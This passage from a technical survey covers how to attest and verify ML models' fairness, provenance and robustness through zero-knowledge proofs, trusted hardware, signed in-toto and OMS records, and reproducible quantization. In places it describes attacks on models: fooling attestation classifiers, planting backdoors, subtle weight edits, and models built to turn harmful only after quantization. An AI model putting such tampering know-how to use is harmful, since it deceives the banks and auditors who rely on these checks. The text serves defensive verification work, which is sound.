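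The provider and one auditor carry out the audit interactively, so a bank that did not take part must rely on the auditor's signed account of the result. In contrast, anyone with the verification key can check one of South and colleagues' proofs.

### Bounding the gap from the weights

FairZK avoids running the model at all. It combines the weights with two summary statistics for each input field, such as income: the difference between the two groups' averages, δ, and the furthest that anyone's value lies from their own group's average, Δ. For logistic regression with weights w, Zhang and colleagues prove that

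gap ≤ ¼ × |Σ wδ| + ½ × Σ |w|Δ

The sums run over the fields. The second term is often large because it allows for the most extreme applicants. Suppose a model uses two fields with weights of 0.8 and −0.5. The groups' averages differ by 0.2 and 0.1, and no applicant is more than 2 away from their group's average on either field. The first term is 0.03 and the second is 1.3, which gives a limit of 1.33. Since no gap can exceed 1, or 100 percentage points, this limit doesn't narrow the range of possible gaps.

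The same happened in all 18 models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The actual gaps were between 0 and 0.25, while the limits ranged from 1.17 to 11.74 for logistic regression and from 10 to 2,022 for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models with the same design. Within each dataset and model type, fairer models got lower scores, but the differences could be small. Two neural networks trained on census data had gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 points but scores of 57.0 and 54.8, so a bank would find it hard to choose a pass mark that separated them.

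The formula also bounds the difference in average scores, which can be small even when approval rates differ widely. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages differ by only 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the lender would approve all the men and none of the women.

For neural networks, the provider also has to prove the maximum amount each layer can stretch its input. Calculating this inside a proof would be slow, so the provider calculates it separately and proves only that the answer is right. With this method, FairZK generated a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on one core of a laptop processor. The same technique could help prove Lipschitz certificates of robustness, which also depend on how much each layer can stretch its input.

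FairZK is impressively fast, but the bank would learn little from it about the loan classifier's gap. For logistic regression, the bank does not need this shortcut. Proving the model's predictions on a dataset can establish the actual gap, and in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison this took 5.4 seconds for a census dataset of 45,222 people, against 3 milliseconds for FairZK.

| System | What the provider proves | Largest model tested | Cost of proving |
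|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The model's answers on a given dataset, or a metric calculated from them | 1.07 million parameters; 250,000 for a transformer | 0.1 to 2,781 seconds per answer |
| FairProof | A minimum fairness radius for one applicant | 130 parameters | About a minute per applicant on German loan data |
| OATH | The gap on a calibration dataset, then on customers' decisions | 130 parameters; larger models estimated | About 5,000 seconds per audit for logistic regression |
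| FairZK | A fairness score calculated from weights and summary statistics | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |

None of the four systems fully settles when the auditor should draw the data, as Luck and colleagues' 2026 protocol does.

### Attesting the make-up of training data

Duddu and colleagues' 2023 system for attesting the make-up of training data starts with a quick statistical test and uses slower cryptography only when necessary.

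To prepare the quick test, the bank trains many models on data with different proportions of, for example, women, and then trains its classifier on the models' first layers. The test requires the provider's weights, so it does not suit a provider that wants to keep its model secret.

The table gives equal error rates, which are the error rates when the classifier is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject models equally often. Guessing would give 50%.

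| Training data and property | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census records, proportion of women | 0% | 41% |
| Census records, proportion of white people | 0% | 42% |
| Hand X-rays, proportion of women | 2% | 25% |
| Citation network, average links per paper | 0% | 19% |

On census data, the test was perfect when a group made up all or none of the records, and worst when it made up about half. This is a problem because a regulator is more likely to ask for a balanced dataset than for one with no women. The test performed this poorly even though it accepted any proportion within 10 points of the target.

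A dishonest provider can also adjust the first layer to fool the classifier, then retrain the other layers to recover the model's accuracy. This attack worked every time on the citation network. Duddu and colleagues then trained the classifier on such altered models, which reduced the success rate there to zero, but the attack still worked up to 35% of the time on census data.

When the quick test is not good enough, the provider splits each training record into two random-looking shares and sends them to two separate servers. With numbers that wrap around at 100, an age of 30 could become 84 and 46, and neither share alone reveals the age. The servers jointly check the proportion of women and train the model on the shares. The method makes no statistical errors, but training took 18 to 35 minutes for small networks and required 229 to 1,438 GB of communication. The bank must also trust the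 servers to follow the protocol and not to combine their shares.

Duddu and colleagues suggest setting the quick test to accept only 5% of models that lack the required property, and letting rejected providers appeal through the cryptographic protocol. This saves a lot of work when the quick test is accurate. But for census data in which about half the people were women, the hardened classifier accepted only 14% of the models that met the requirement, so most honest providers would have to appeal.

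### Cryptography or trusted hardware?

| | Cryptographic proof | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost | From milliseconds for a simple model to 46 minutes per token for a small transformer | Usually a few percent on long tasks |
| Model size | Full audits practical mainly for small models | PAL\*M ran benchmarks on a model with 8 billion parameters |
| Properties | Any that the provider can express as constraints, often with special design work | Any that a program can measure |
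| What the bank trusts | The cryptography, its setup and the constraints | The chip makers, the machine's physical security and the program |

Proof systems can now handle single answers from larger models. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" describes a system that uses graphics processors to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model in 15 minutes. At that speed, a provider would need about 48 days to prove 4,600 one-token answers one after another. Benchmarks that require longer replies would take much longer, and some require proof of more than the model's output. To prove a programming score without revealing the code, for example, the provider would also have to prove what happened when the code ran.

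Training is even harder to prove. One reported range for logistic regression is 518 to 4,200 times the training time, but it comes without details of the hardware or dataset, so it is only a rough guide. At those rates, an hour of training would take between three weeks and six months to prove. By comparison, Laminator's training attestations added at most 0.32% to training time inside an enclave.

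The case for cryptography is strongest when the provider owns the server and could carry out the physical attacks described earlier. Duddu and colleagues ruled out TEEs in 2023 because of side-channel attacks, but Duddu later led the work on Laminator, which relies on a TEE.

South and colleagues' system depends on public parameters created from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute to the parameters, and the system is secure if at least one of them destroys their secret. The bank also needs someone to examine the constraints, just as it needs someone to examine a program that runs in a TEE, because a mistake in either could produce a valid attestation of the wrong figure.

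For a small loan classifier, the extra computation is justified because it removes the need to trust the provider's hardware. The provider could prove the size of the model's fairness gap on several thousand fresh applications in minutes. For a large language model, trusted hardware is the more practical choice, preferably in a data centre that the provider does not control.

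## Writing the result into a signed provenance record

A hardware report or a zero-knowledge proof is evidence that a calculation took place. It may leave out the score needed for approval, where the applicants came from and when the result stops applying. The bank will need these details if someone challenges a loan decision a year later. The auditor can include them with the result in the model's provenance record, the linked set of signed statements about how the model was made, changed and tested.

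### The fairness result as a record

in-toto is an open-source project that defines a common format for signed statements about software. The subject of an in-toto statement identifies a file by its digest, and the predicate holds information about that file. The illustrative record below contains the result of the earlier invented audit of the loan classifier. The fairness predicate is invented too. The digests are only fragments, and a real record would have web addresses in the two type fields.

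```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "loan-classifier", "digest": { "sha256": "7c1e..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "fairness result v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "metric": "demographic parity gap",
    "counts": {
      "men":   { "approved": 960, "total": 1600 },
      "women": { "approved": 208, "total": 400 }
    },
    "estimate": 0.08,
    "interval95": [0.025, 0.135],
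    "threshold": 0.10,
    "rule": "pass if the whole interval is below the threshold",
    "verdict": "unresolved",
    "auditSet":      { "digest": { "sha256": "a94b..." } },
    "measuringCode": { "digest": { "sha256": "03df..." } },
    "measuredOn": "2026-11-16",
    "validity": {
      "until": "2027-05-16",
      "approvalCutoff": 0.62,
      "precision": "32-bit",
      "monthlyApprovalRate": [0.53, 0.63],
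      "population": "UK applications, 2024; blank gender fields left out"
    }
  }
}
```

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the subject must have a digest, but its name is optional. Programs match a statement to a file purely by digest, so a provider cannot transfer the result to another model by giving it the same name. A statement can list several digests of one file, computed with different hash functions, and a match on any of them is enough. The bank should therefore accept only hash functions it considers secure. Otherwise, someone could exploit a broken hash function to pass off a different model as the one in the statement.

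A provider that keeps its model secret can still use this format. Since version 1.1 of the framework, in-toto has allowed any immutable identifier in the digest field, which could include the commitment that a zero-knowledge proof refers to.

The standard in-toto file description can identify the audit set and the measuring program by web address instead of by digest, but the provider could later replace the file at either address.

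### Which fields a program can check

| Field | What a program can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Digests | Whether they match the files, if the bank has them | Whether the audit set suits the bank, or the program counts correctly |
| Counts, estimate, interval and verdict | Whether the other figures and the verdict follow from the counts | Whether the counts came from a real test |
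| Metric, threshold and rule | Whether they match what the bank asked for | Whether they are a sensible test of fairness |
| Cut-off and precision | Whether they match the settings in use | Whether the auditor used the same settings |
| Dates | Whether the record has expired | Whether the auditor gave the true date |
| Population | Whether the field is blank | Whether the description is accurate |

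If the auditor had typed "pass" as the verdict, a program could recalculate the interval from the counts and detect the mistake, because the top of the interval is above the threshold.

The population field is free text, which only a person can properly interpret. Conditions of validity are more useful as numbers, because a program can check whether the monthly approval rate is still between 53% and 63% but can't apply a condition such as "valid unless the applicants change significantly". This check is only a rough warning sign, since the gap between men and women could change while the overall rate stayed the same.

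### The signature and the signer

The auditor puts the statement in an envelope, a small file that also holds a signature over the statement's exact contents. Changing "unresolved" to "pass" in the statement would invalidate the signature.

The auditor can sign with a long-lived secret key, but a thief who copied the key could sign false records until someone noticed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative that avoids keeping such a key:

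1. The auditor logs in through an existing account. An automated measuring system can identify itself in a similar way.
2. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and expires soon afterwards.
3. The auditor's software signs the record and enters the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.
4. The log returns a proof that it contains the entry, and the auditor distributes this proof with the record.

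A transparency log is a public list to which its operator can add entries but not secretly change or remove them. The log does not stop a rogue employee from signing a false record in the auditor's name, but the auditor can watch the log for signatures it did not authorize. The proof also lets the bank verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

If the log entry has a reliable timestamp, it can also serve as independent evidence that the provider committed to its model before the auditor drew the audit set.

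The log records statements without checking whether they are true, and it does not show tests that nobody entered. The bank could make selective reporting harder by requiring the provider to log each planned test before running it.

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the auditor's key or account signed this exact record, not that the counts in it are true. To support the counts, the auditor can add the digest of a hardware report or zero-knowledge proof to the predicate.

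### OpenSSF Model Signing

The bank also needs to know that it has the model the auditor measured. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed a common format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and OpenSSF published the format that June.

An OMS signature covers a manifest, which lists the model's files and their digests. To verify the model, the bank checks the signature, computes each file's digest and compares it with the one in the manifest. According to CoSAI, separate digests let computers process the files in parallel. They also let users check only the files they need when a site offers the same model in several formats. The software can combine the digests into one root digest, which other statements can use to identify the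 whole model.

An OMS signer can use Sigstore, a company's own certificate system, a self-signed certificate or a plain key pair (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025). With either of the last two, the bank has to find out from another source whose key it is.

Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, added in version 1.1.0, to ignore files in the model's folder that the manifest does not cover. If one of those files held the loan classifier's approval cut-off, the provider could change the cut-off, and with it the fairness gap, without affecting the signature check. The bank should therefore require the manifest to cover every file that can change a decision. It should also keep the checking software up to date, since version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made the command-line tool report success when verification had failed.

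NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and CoSAI describes the catalogue as the first major model hub to offer such signatures. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting OMS. A contributor to the signing project noted in ralphbean's *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that Hugging Face did not yet sign the models it received.

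When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the OMS format, it did not yet support custom fields, which could hold measured properties. They planned to work with CoSAI to add details such as training data sources, hardware and compliance. They also listed dataset signatures as a future step.

### One signature or several

Developers disagree about whether the model's signature should eventually cover test results. CoSAI notes that OMS can be extended, for example with a field for a model card. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues for keeping information out of the OMS signature if a separate statement can represent it better.

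Auditors may test a model months after its release. If the model's signature covered a file of test results, adding a new result would change that file and make the signature check fail. Putting each result in a separate statement lets each auditor sign its own without affecting anyone else's.

This is the better arrangement for fairness results, which come from different signers and expire at different times. But someone who passes the model on can easily remove an unfavourable statement. ralphbean suggests that users require certain statements from certain signers. The bank would then notice if a statement it expected was missing, but not if someone had removed one it had never heard of.

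CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for signing:

- **Level 1, basic artifact integrity:** a signature links the model's files to a signer.
- **Level 2, signature chaining and lineage:** linked signatures show which other models and components the model depends on.
- **Level 3, structured attestations:** signed records describe the model's development, properties and compliance in a form that automatic rules can use.

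An OMS signature alone reaches level 1, while the fairness record belongs at level 3. The levels describe how well an organization keeps records and are a poor guide to how well it measures, so a provider could reach level 3 with a fairness test on 50 applicants. Organizations also reach different levels, so a bank with automatic rules for level 3 records may receive a model with only a basic signature and have to decide what to do without the other records.

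### Other formats for measured results

Several formats could hold all or part of the fairness result. Most began as ways to record how software or media is made. The newest is a proposal by Sharif (2026), *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*.

| Format | What it mainly records | Where the 8-point gap could go |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto test result, version 0.1 | Whether tests passed | No field for a number |
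| in-toto SCAI | Attributes of software, with evidence | A free-text attribute |
| SLSA provenance | How a system built a file, and from what | No suitable field |
| CycloneDX bill of materials | Components, including models and datasets | A performance metric, stored as text |
| SPDX 3 bill of materials | Components, including models and datasets | A metric field, stored as text |
| C2PA manifest | Where a file came from | A linked model card, under future guidance |
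| Sharif's proposal | Steps from training data to a model's answers | No suitable field |

The in-toto test-result predicate contains an overall result of "passed", "warned" or "failed", a reference to the test's configuration, and lists of the tests with each outcome. An unresolved fairness result could be recorded as a warning. But the implementation documented in pkg.go.dev's *predicate* (2026) also lists skipped tests as warnings, so a reader could not tell a test with too few applicants to resolve from one that nobody ran.

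SCAI fits property claims better. in-toto describes it as a format for evidence-based assertions about software, so an auditor could state the fairness result and link it to the full measurements. The bank and auditor would still have to agree on the wording, because a program cannot reliably compare two free-text attributes.

**Build records.** SLSA, now at version 1.2, is a set of guidelines for protecting software from tampering. Its provenance format could record that a training system produced the loan classifier from particular data and code. SLSA does not address organizations that deliberately produce malicious software, so a good SLSA rating would not rule out a backdoor planted by the provider.

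**Bills of materials.** CycloneDX comes closest to the illustrative fairness record. Its model card has fields for a metric's name, value and confidence interval, and for the group it applies to. SPDX 3 can record a metric and the decision cut-off used to calculate it. Both formats store these figures as text, so one provider could write "0.08" and another "8 points". A program could compare them only if the providers had agreed on a convention.

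Sharif criticizes both formats for lacking cryptographic verification, but an auditor can put a bill of materials inside another statement and sign that statement. Version 1.2.0 of the in-toto framework added a predicate for SPDX 3 documents, according to release notes reproduced on GitLab's *Go* update page.

**Media manifests.** C2PA is an industry standard for recording the origin and editing history of photographs and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to models. A model's manifest can list its files, its training data and any base model, each with a digest. It can also give separate digests for the training, test and evaluation data.

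If a manifest includes a digest for every training record, the bank can check whether any record in its audit set also appears in the training data, though this finds only exact copies. Atlas, an Intel research project that CoSAI cites, also uses C2PA manifests for models.

Sharif's Internet-Draft covers the training data, the model's weights, any quantized version, the deployed system and each answer. Its sample training record has one field declaring that all the data is licensed and another giving the number of documents flagged in a search for poisoned data. A program can read these fields, but a provider could enter "0 documents flagged" without running the search.

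The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif intended it to become a standard, but publication as a draft does not imply IETF endorsement. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

### Linking the dataset to the deployed model

Separate statements form a chain when they contain the same digests. In the table, D is the digest of the loan classifier's training set and M is the model's root digest.

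| Statement | Signer | Subject | Other digests in the predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Credit bureau | D | None |
| Training | Provider | M | D and the training program |
| Fairness result | Auditor | M | The audit set and measuring program |
| Deployment | Whoever runs the service | The service's configuration | M |

The bank starts with the deployment statement, finds M, and looks for other statements about M. In the training statement it finds D, which it uses to find the credit bureau's statement. If the provider deployed a different version of the model, its digest would not match M, and the chain would break. SLSA's *verification summary* also matches the digest of an input in one statement to the subject of another.

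Everyone has to calculate the model's root digest the same way. If the auditor includes a configuration file that the provider leaves out, they will get different digests for the same model, and a program will not match their statements to each other.

Digests can link statements from organizations that have never worked together. In an example from ralphbean, a developer signs a model, a public site signs the copy it receives, and a company's security team verifies both signatures and adds its own. Another team in the company then tests the model and signs the results. Before the model goes into use, the server checks for signatures from both teams. The subject of every statement is the same root digest.

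A link shows only that a signer included a digest in a statement. The provider could train the classifier on one dataset but put the digest of a cleaner one in the training statement, and all the digests in the chain would still match. A training attestation from trusted hardware would be evidence that the provider used the listed data.

In Sharif's proposal, each record instead contains the digest of the previous signed record, so nobody can replace the original statement about the training data with a more favorable one. But if the credit bureau corrects a mistake and signs its statement again, every later link has to change. Linking through the digests of the data and model avoids this, though the bank may then have to choose between conflicting statements about the same dataset.

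The proposal also lets a provider prove that one record was in the training set without disclosing the rest. The provider computes a digest for each record, then repeatedly combines digests in pairs until only one remains, which it signs. To prove that a particular loan was in a set of 50,000, it reveals the loan record and at most 16 other digests, from which anyone can recalculate the signed digest.

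For each answer, the system signs the time and the digests of the request, the answer and the model's weights. Sharif recommends changing the signing key at least once a month and removing the old public key from the provider's website 30 days later. The provider keeps old keys in its archive. A dispute over a loan could begin long after the key is removed from the website, so the bank should save the public key and the signed deployment record with each decision instead of relying on the provider for them.

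## When the model is changed

The fairness and robustness attestations for the loan classifier identify the model file by its digest. Any edit to the file changes the digest, so the old attestations don't apply to the edited model the bank is now using. Providers often edit finished models by fine-tuning them (training them further on new data), pruning them (removing weights that have little effect), or quantizing them (storing their weights with fewer bits).

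Each change to a model requires hashing and signing it again, as Spoczynski and Melara (2025) note in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. Hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes. They propose hashing on the GPU and arranging the digests in a tree, so that a change to a few layers requires new digests only for those layers. The tree would save little hashing after quantization, which rewrites most of the weights. An adapter leaves the base model's files and digest unchanged, so a claim about an adapted model must name both the base model and the adapter.

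New digests and signatures identify the new file, but the bank also needs to know whether the property still holds. The provider can respond in three ways:

| Response | What the provider does | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Measure again | Repeats the measurement on the new model | The new model's result |
| Bound the change | Shows that the old and new models rarely disagree, and adjusts the old result | A worst case for the new model |
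| Prove how the new file was made | Shows that a stated operation turned the old file into the new one | Which model the new one came from |

An attested transformation, such as the signed quantization step in Attestable Audits, proves only which model the new one was made from. The bank also needs either a new measurement of the property or a bound on how much the transformation could have changed it.

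It is usually best to measure accuracy and fairness again, because running a small classifier on a few thousand records takes little work. Fresh data may be harder to get, since each new version needs an audit set that the provider has not seen. If the provider knows which versions it will release, it can instead commit to all of them before the first audit, and the auditor can choose a sample large enough for that many models.

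### Bounds from disagreement

Suppose the old and new classifiers give different decisions on a fraction d of applicants. On everyone else they are right or wrong together, so their accuracies differ by at most d. If the old classifier is 90% accurate and d is 2%, the new one is between 88% and 92% accurate.

The bank can measure d by running both models on this month's applications, without waiting to learn who repaid, which may take years. However, the old accuracy figure must still hold for this month's applicants.

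If the original and changed models disagree on a fraction a of men and a fraction b of women, the demographic parity gap can move by at most a + b, as with the rounding in zero-knowledge proofs.

In the earlier audit, the classifier approved 960 of 1,600 men (60%) and 208 of 400 women (52%), a gap of 8 percentage points. Suppose an 8-bit version changes the decision for 32 of the men (2%) and 12 of the women (3%). In the worst case, all 32 men go from refused to approved and all 12 women go from approved to refused. The new version then approves 992 men (62%) and 196 women (49%), a gap of 13 points. If all the changes go the other way, the gap falls to 3 points.

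Equalized odds has a weaker bound, because the disagreements could all involve people with the same outcome. If 10% of the women defaulted and all the disagreements among women involved defaulters, the models would disagree on 30% of female defaulters, and the women's false positive rate could move by 30 percentage points.

Disagreement rates are estimates. With 32 changed decisions among 1,600 men and 12 among 400 women, the true rates could plausibly be as high as 2.8% and 5.2%, so the gap could move by 8 points instead of 5. The original gap was measured at 8 points, but its interval reached 13.5. Adding the possible 8-point change to 13.5 gives a worst case of about 21.5 points for the new version, which is too high to be useful.

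The bank can estimate the change in the gap much more precisely by counting the decisions that changed in each direction. If 16 men gained approval and 16 lost it, and six women gained it and six lost it, the measured gap is still 8 points. The estimated change is zero, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, compared with about 5.5 points for the gap itself. The margin is smaller because both models scored the same applicants and most decisions did not change.

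Anyone who has run both models on people whose sex is recorded can make this comparison. The a + b bound is therefore mainly useful when the provider discloses only disagreement rates, or when someone has proved a limit on disagreement instead of estimating it from a sample. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove that a pruned network behaves equivalently to the original across large parts of the input space, instead of only around chosen inputs.

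A proved limit on how much two networks' scores differ can also transfer a robustness certificate from one to the other. If no score differs by more than τ (tau), the winning class's lead differs by at most 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this relation to certify a network by checking a pruned copy. If τ is 0.1 and "approve" leads by more than 0.2 everywhere within the certified radius in the pruned copy, the original network also approves everywhere within that radius.

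### Updating a smoothing certificate

Randomized smoothing, which certifies the majority answer over noisy copies of an input, is slow to repeat after every change. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, avoid much of the work by applying a disagreement bound to the noisy copies. For one loan application, the method works as follows:

1. When certifying the original model, the provider saves p, the lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. It also saves the random seeds and the model's answers.
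2. It uses the seeds to recreate some of the same noisy copies and runs the changed model on them.
3. It counts the disagreements and computes ζ (zeta), an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate.
4. If p − ζ is above one half, it reports the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

At worst, every disagreement is on a copy where the original model gave the winning answer, so the changed model gives that answer on at least p − ζ of the copies. If σ is 0.5, p is 0.99 and ζ is 0.01, the radius shrinks from about 1.16 to 1.03. The error rates of the two steps add up, so if each is one in 1,000, the new certificate could be wrong in up to two runs in 1,000.

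The method saves work because a rate near zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near 50%. For the same precision, a 50% rate takes about five times as many samples as a 5% rate. The average disagreement rate, ζ, was low. With 8-bit weights, it was 0.9% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% for one trained on ImageNet. After pruning the smallest 10% of weights, it was 1.0% and 0.8%, respectively.

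The largest speedup was 4.1 times. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images for the 8-bit network took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91 to reach the same average radius. Speedups on ImageNet were much smaller, for example from 53.9 hours to 40.6. These times exclude certifying the original model.

The method stops helping in three situations:

- **p is close to 1.** At σ = 0.5, subtracting 0.01 from a p of 0.80 reduces the radius by only 0.02, but subtracting it from 0.999 reduces the radius by 0.40. Above a cut-off of 0.99 or 0.995, the program therefore certifies the changed model in the ordinary way.
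- **The models disagree too often.** With 20% of the weights pruned, the speedup ranged from 1.63 down to 0.87, which means the method was sometimes slower than starting again.
- **The provider can afford many samples.** Once the new run used about 70% as many noisy copies as the original, ordinary certification gave radii at least as large.

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, tested an adapted version of the method on image classifiers whose classes the user defines in words. Rewording the classes changes the classifier and can alter more of its answers than quantization does. On ImageNet, the adapted method ran at between 0.94 and 1.68 times the ordinary speed.

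Reusing the seeds is risky if the provider is dishonest. The confidence bound assumes that nobody built the changed model around those noisy copies. A provider that has the seeds could train a model to agree with the original on exactly those copies and disagree elsewhere. The bank should supply new seeds after the provider commits to the changed model. Both models then have to process the new copies. This loses part of the speedup, because reusing the seeds made the disagreement estimate twice as fast.

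### Reusing deterministic proofs

Complete verification tools spend much of their time finding good ways to split a problem into cases. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) built IVAN, a tool that saves the splits from the original network's proof. It removes those that helped little and starts the changed network's proof from the remaining splits.

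IVAN reuses the plan of the old proof but still proves every case for the changed network, so the new proof is as strong as one made from scratch. The changed network must have the same arrangement of neurons as the original.

On image classifiers, IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as starting again when the changed network used 16-bit weights, and 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast with 8-bit weights, which differ more from the originals. It helped most with hard problems. One proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5 because the tool considered 28 cases and sub-cases instead of 345. Easy proofs, which were already quick, became slightly slower.

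Some fine-tuning changes only a network's last layer. For this case, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues proved that the saved splits still work if the weights change by no more than a certain limit. In the simplest version, the limit is the margin by which the original proof succeeded, divided by the largest possible length of the last layer's input. If the proof showed that the approval score stays at least 0.6 above the cut-off, and the input's length is at most 10, the same splits will work as long as the weights change by at most 0.06, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

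Other tools reuse more of the proof but apply to fewer situations. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that saves combinations of neuron states it has already ruled out and reuses them for narrower questions about the same network. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. Quantization changes the weights, which may make a ruled-out combination possible, so the saved results are no longer safe to use. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found that reusing parts of proofs made verification at most 2.1 times as fast, even in favourable cases.

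These savings help a provider that releases many versions of a small classifier. They do not make large models practical to verify, since the largest network in the IVAN tests had fewer than 10,000 neurons.

### Rebuilding a quantized file exactly

People who run language models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, often made by someone other than the original developer. A signature on the quantized file identifies who published it but does not show that it came from the original model. If quantizing a model always produced the same file, anyone could check where the file came from by quantizing the original again and comparing digests.

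Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders could rebuild published model files. They checked the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face as of August 2026. GGUF is the file format used by llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Two repositories contained no model weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild its file exactly. GGUF has no field for the compiler, processor type or floating-point settings used to make a file, and no repository's model card gave them in full. Only 19 cards named the llama.cpp release.

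It may still be possible to rebuild the files. For up to 148 of the repositories, an outsider could in principle get the original weights and any other data the quantizer used, so the main thing missing was a record of the software and settings. A determined outsider could also try guessing the settings, which worked for at least three of the 198.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the model card, they could reproduce one. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs, and five on an ARM-based Mac.

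A model labelled "Q4_K_M" appears to have 4-bit weights, but publishers often keep some parts at higher precision. For three of the models, the publisher's choices differed from the software's standard recipe for that label.

In **floating-point contraction**, a compiler combines the multiplication and addition in a × b + c into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. For example, with three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 is 1.2321, which rounds to 1.23, so subtracting 1.23 gives 0. The combined operation subtracts 1.23 before rounding and gives 0.0021.

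Such a small difference can change the quantized file because llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. When two scales are almost equally good, rounding can determine which one is chosen, which changes the stored weights. By default, the ARM compiler combined the operations and the x86 build did not. In one test, turning off this contraction made the two computers produce identical files for all four formats. A standard measure of prediction error rose by 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not adopted a proposal to turn contraction off by default.

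The one file that Liu and Tsai could not reproduce on x86 came from an older release, which also adapts the program to the processor it is compiled on. On ARM, two more files differed, but only in how they stored blocks of zeros, so their digests changed even though their weights were numerically identical.

Quantization can also depend on a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and text, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched those in the published file. The typical difference was only about one part in 18,000, yet using the new file changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 weight tables. Anyone rebuilding the quantized model therefore needs the publisher's calibration file.

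Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest listing the inputs:

| Manifest entry | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the full-precision model | Identifies the starting point |
| Precision of every part | The format's name does not determine it |
| Digest of the calibration file | Recomputing the file gives different values |
| Software release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting | Each can change the stored weights |
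| Text-processing files and chat template | They are part of the package and can affect behaviour |

Independent rebuilders would then publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log, so ordinary users would not have to repeat the work. Sharif's proposed format for lifecycle records includes digests of the quantization tool and of the model before and after quantization. But the tool's digest only identifies a particular program, and a rebuilder with a different processor also needs to know how to build an equivalent one.

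Accepting an approximate match would be easier but unsafe. If rebuilders tolerate the differences that arise between computers without tampering, someone could hide about two million small edits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even tiny edits can matter if they are carefully chosen. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the weights for a single word and made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected the change.

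Checking a random sample of the file is also inefficient. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If someone altered 100 of them, a rebuilder would have to check about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, so rebuilding the whole file makes more sense.

Exact rebuilding may not work for methods that quantize on a GPU, where calculations can vary more. The provider can attest such quantization in a TEE instead.

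Even a perfect match shows only that the quantizer followed the stated steps. A model can be designed to behave well at full precision but harmfully once quantized, and an exact rebuild would reproduce the harmful version.

### What quantization does to fairness and safety

Ordinary quantization can also change a property without anyone intending it, and the change can go in either direction.

**Robustness.** *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes earlier research in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than their full-precision versions. But those attacks were not designed for quantized networks, so the result may be partly due to the attacks being weak.

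**Fairness.** Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten language models with 50 quantized versions on 13 bias tests. Many answers changed even when the overall bias score did not change significantly. On two multiple-choice tests, 13% to 14% of answers changed, and on one test of open-ended replies, 21% switched between biased and unbiased. A language model judged the open-ended replies and overcounted changes on some of the tests.

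Low-confidence answers changed 10% to 21% of the time, while high-confidence answers changed less than 2% on most tests.

An average can stay steady while bias rises for some groups and falls for others. Across quantized versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while biased answers about men rose by 7%. On the test closest to the bank's problem, which asks whether a person will default on a loan, quantization had a negligible effect on the overall scores.

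Only about 2% of bias scores changed significantly in versions with 8-bit weights, compared with 9% to 13% for the various 4-bit methods. But large changes can still occur with 8-bit weights. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama model had a demographic parity gap of 6.1 points at full precision. One 8-bit method raised it to 13.8 points, another lowered it to 0.6, and a 4-bit method lowered it to 0.2. A gap may also narrow partly because the quantized model selects more people, as in Zhang and Chu's employment test.

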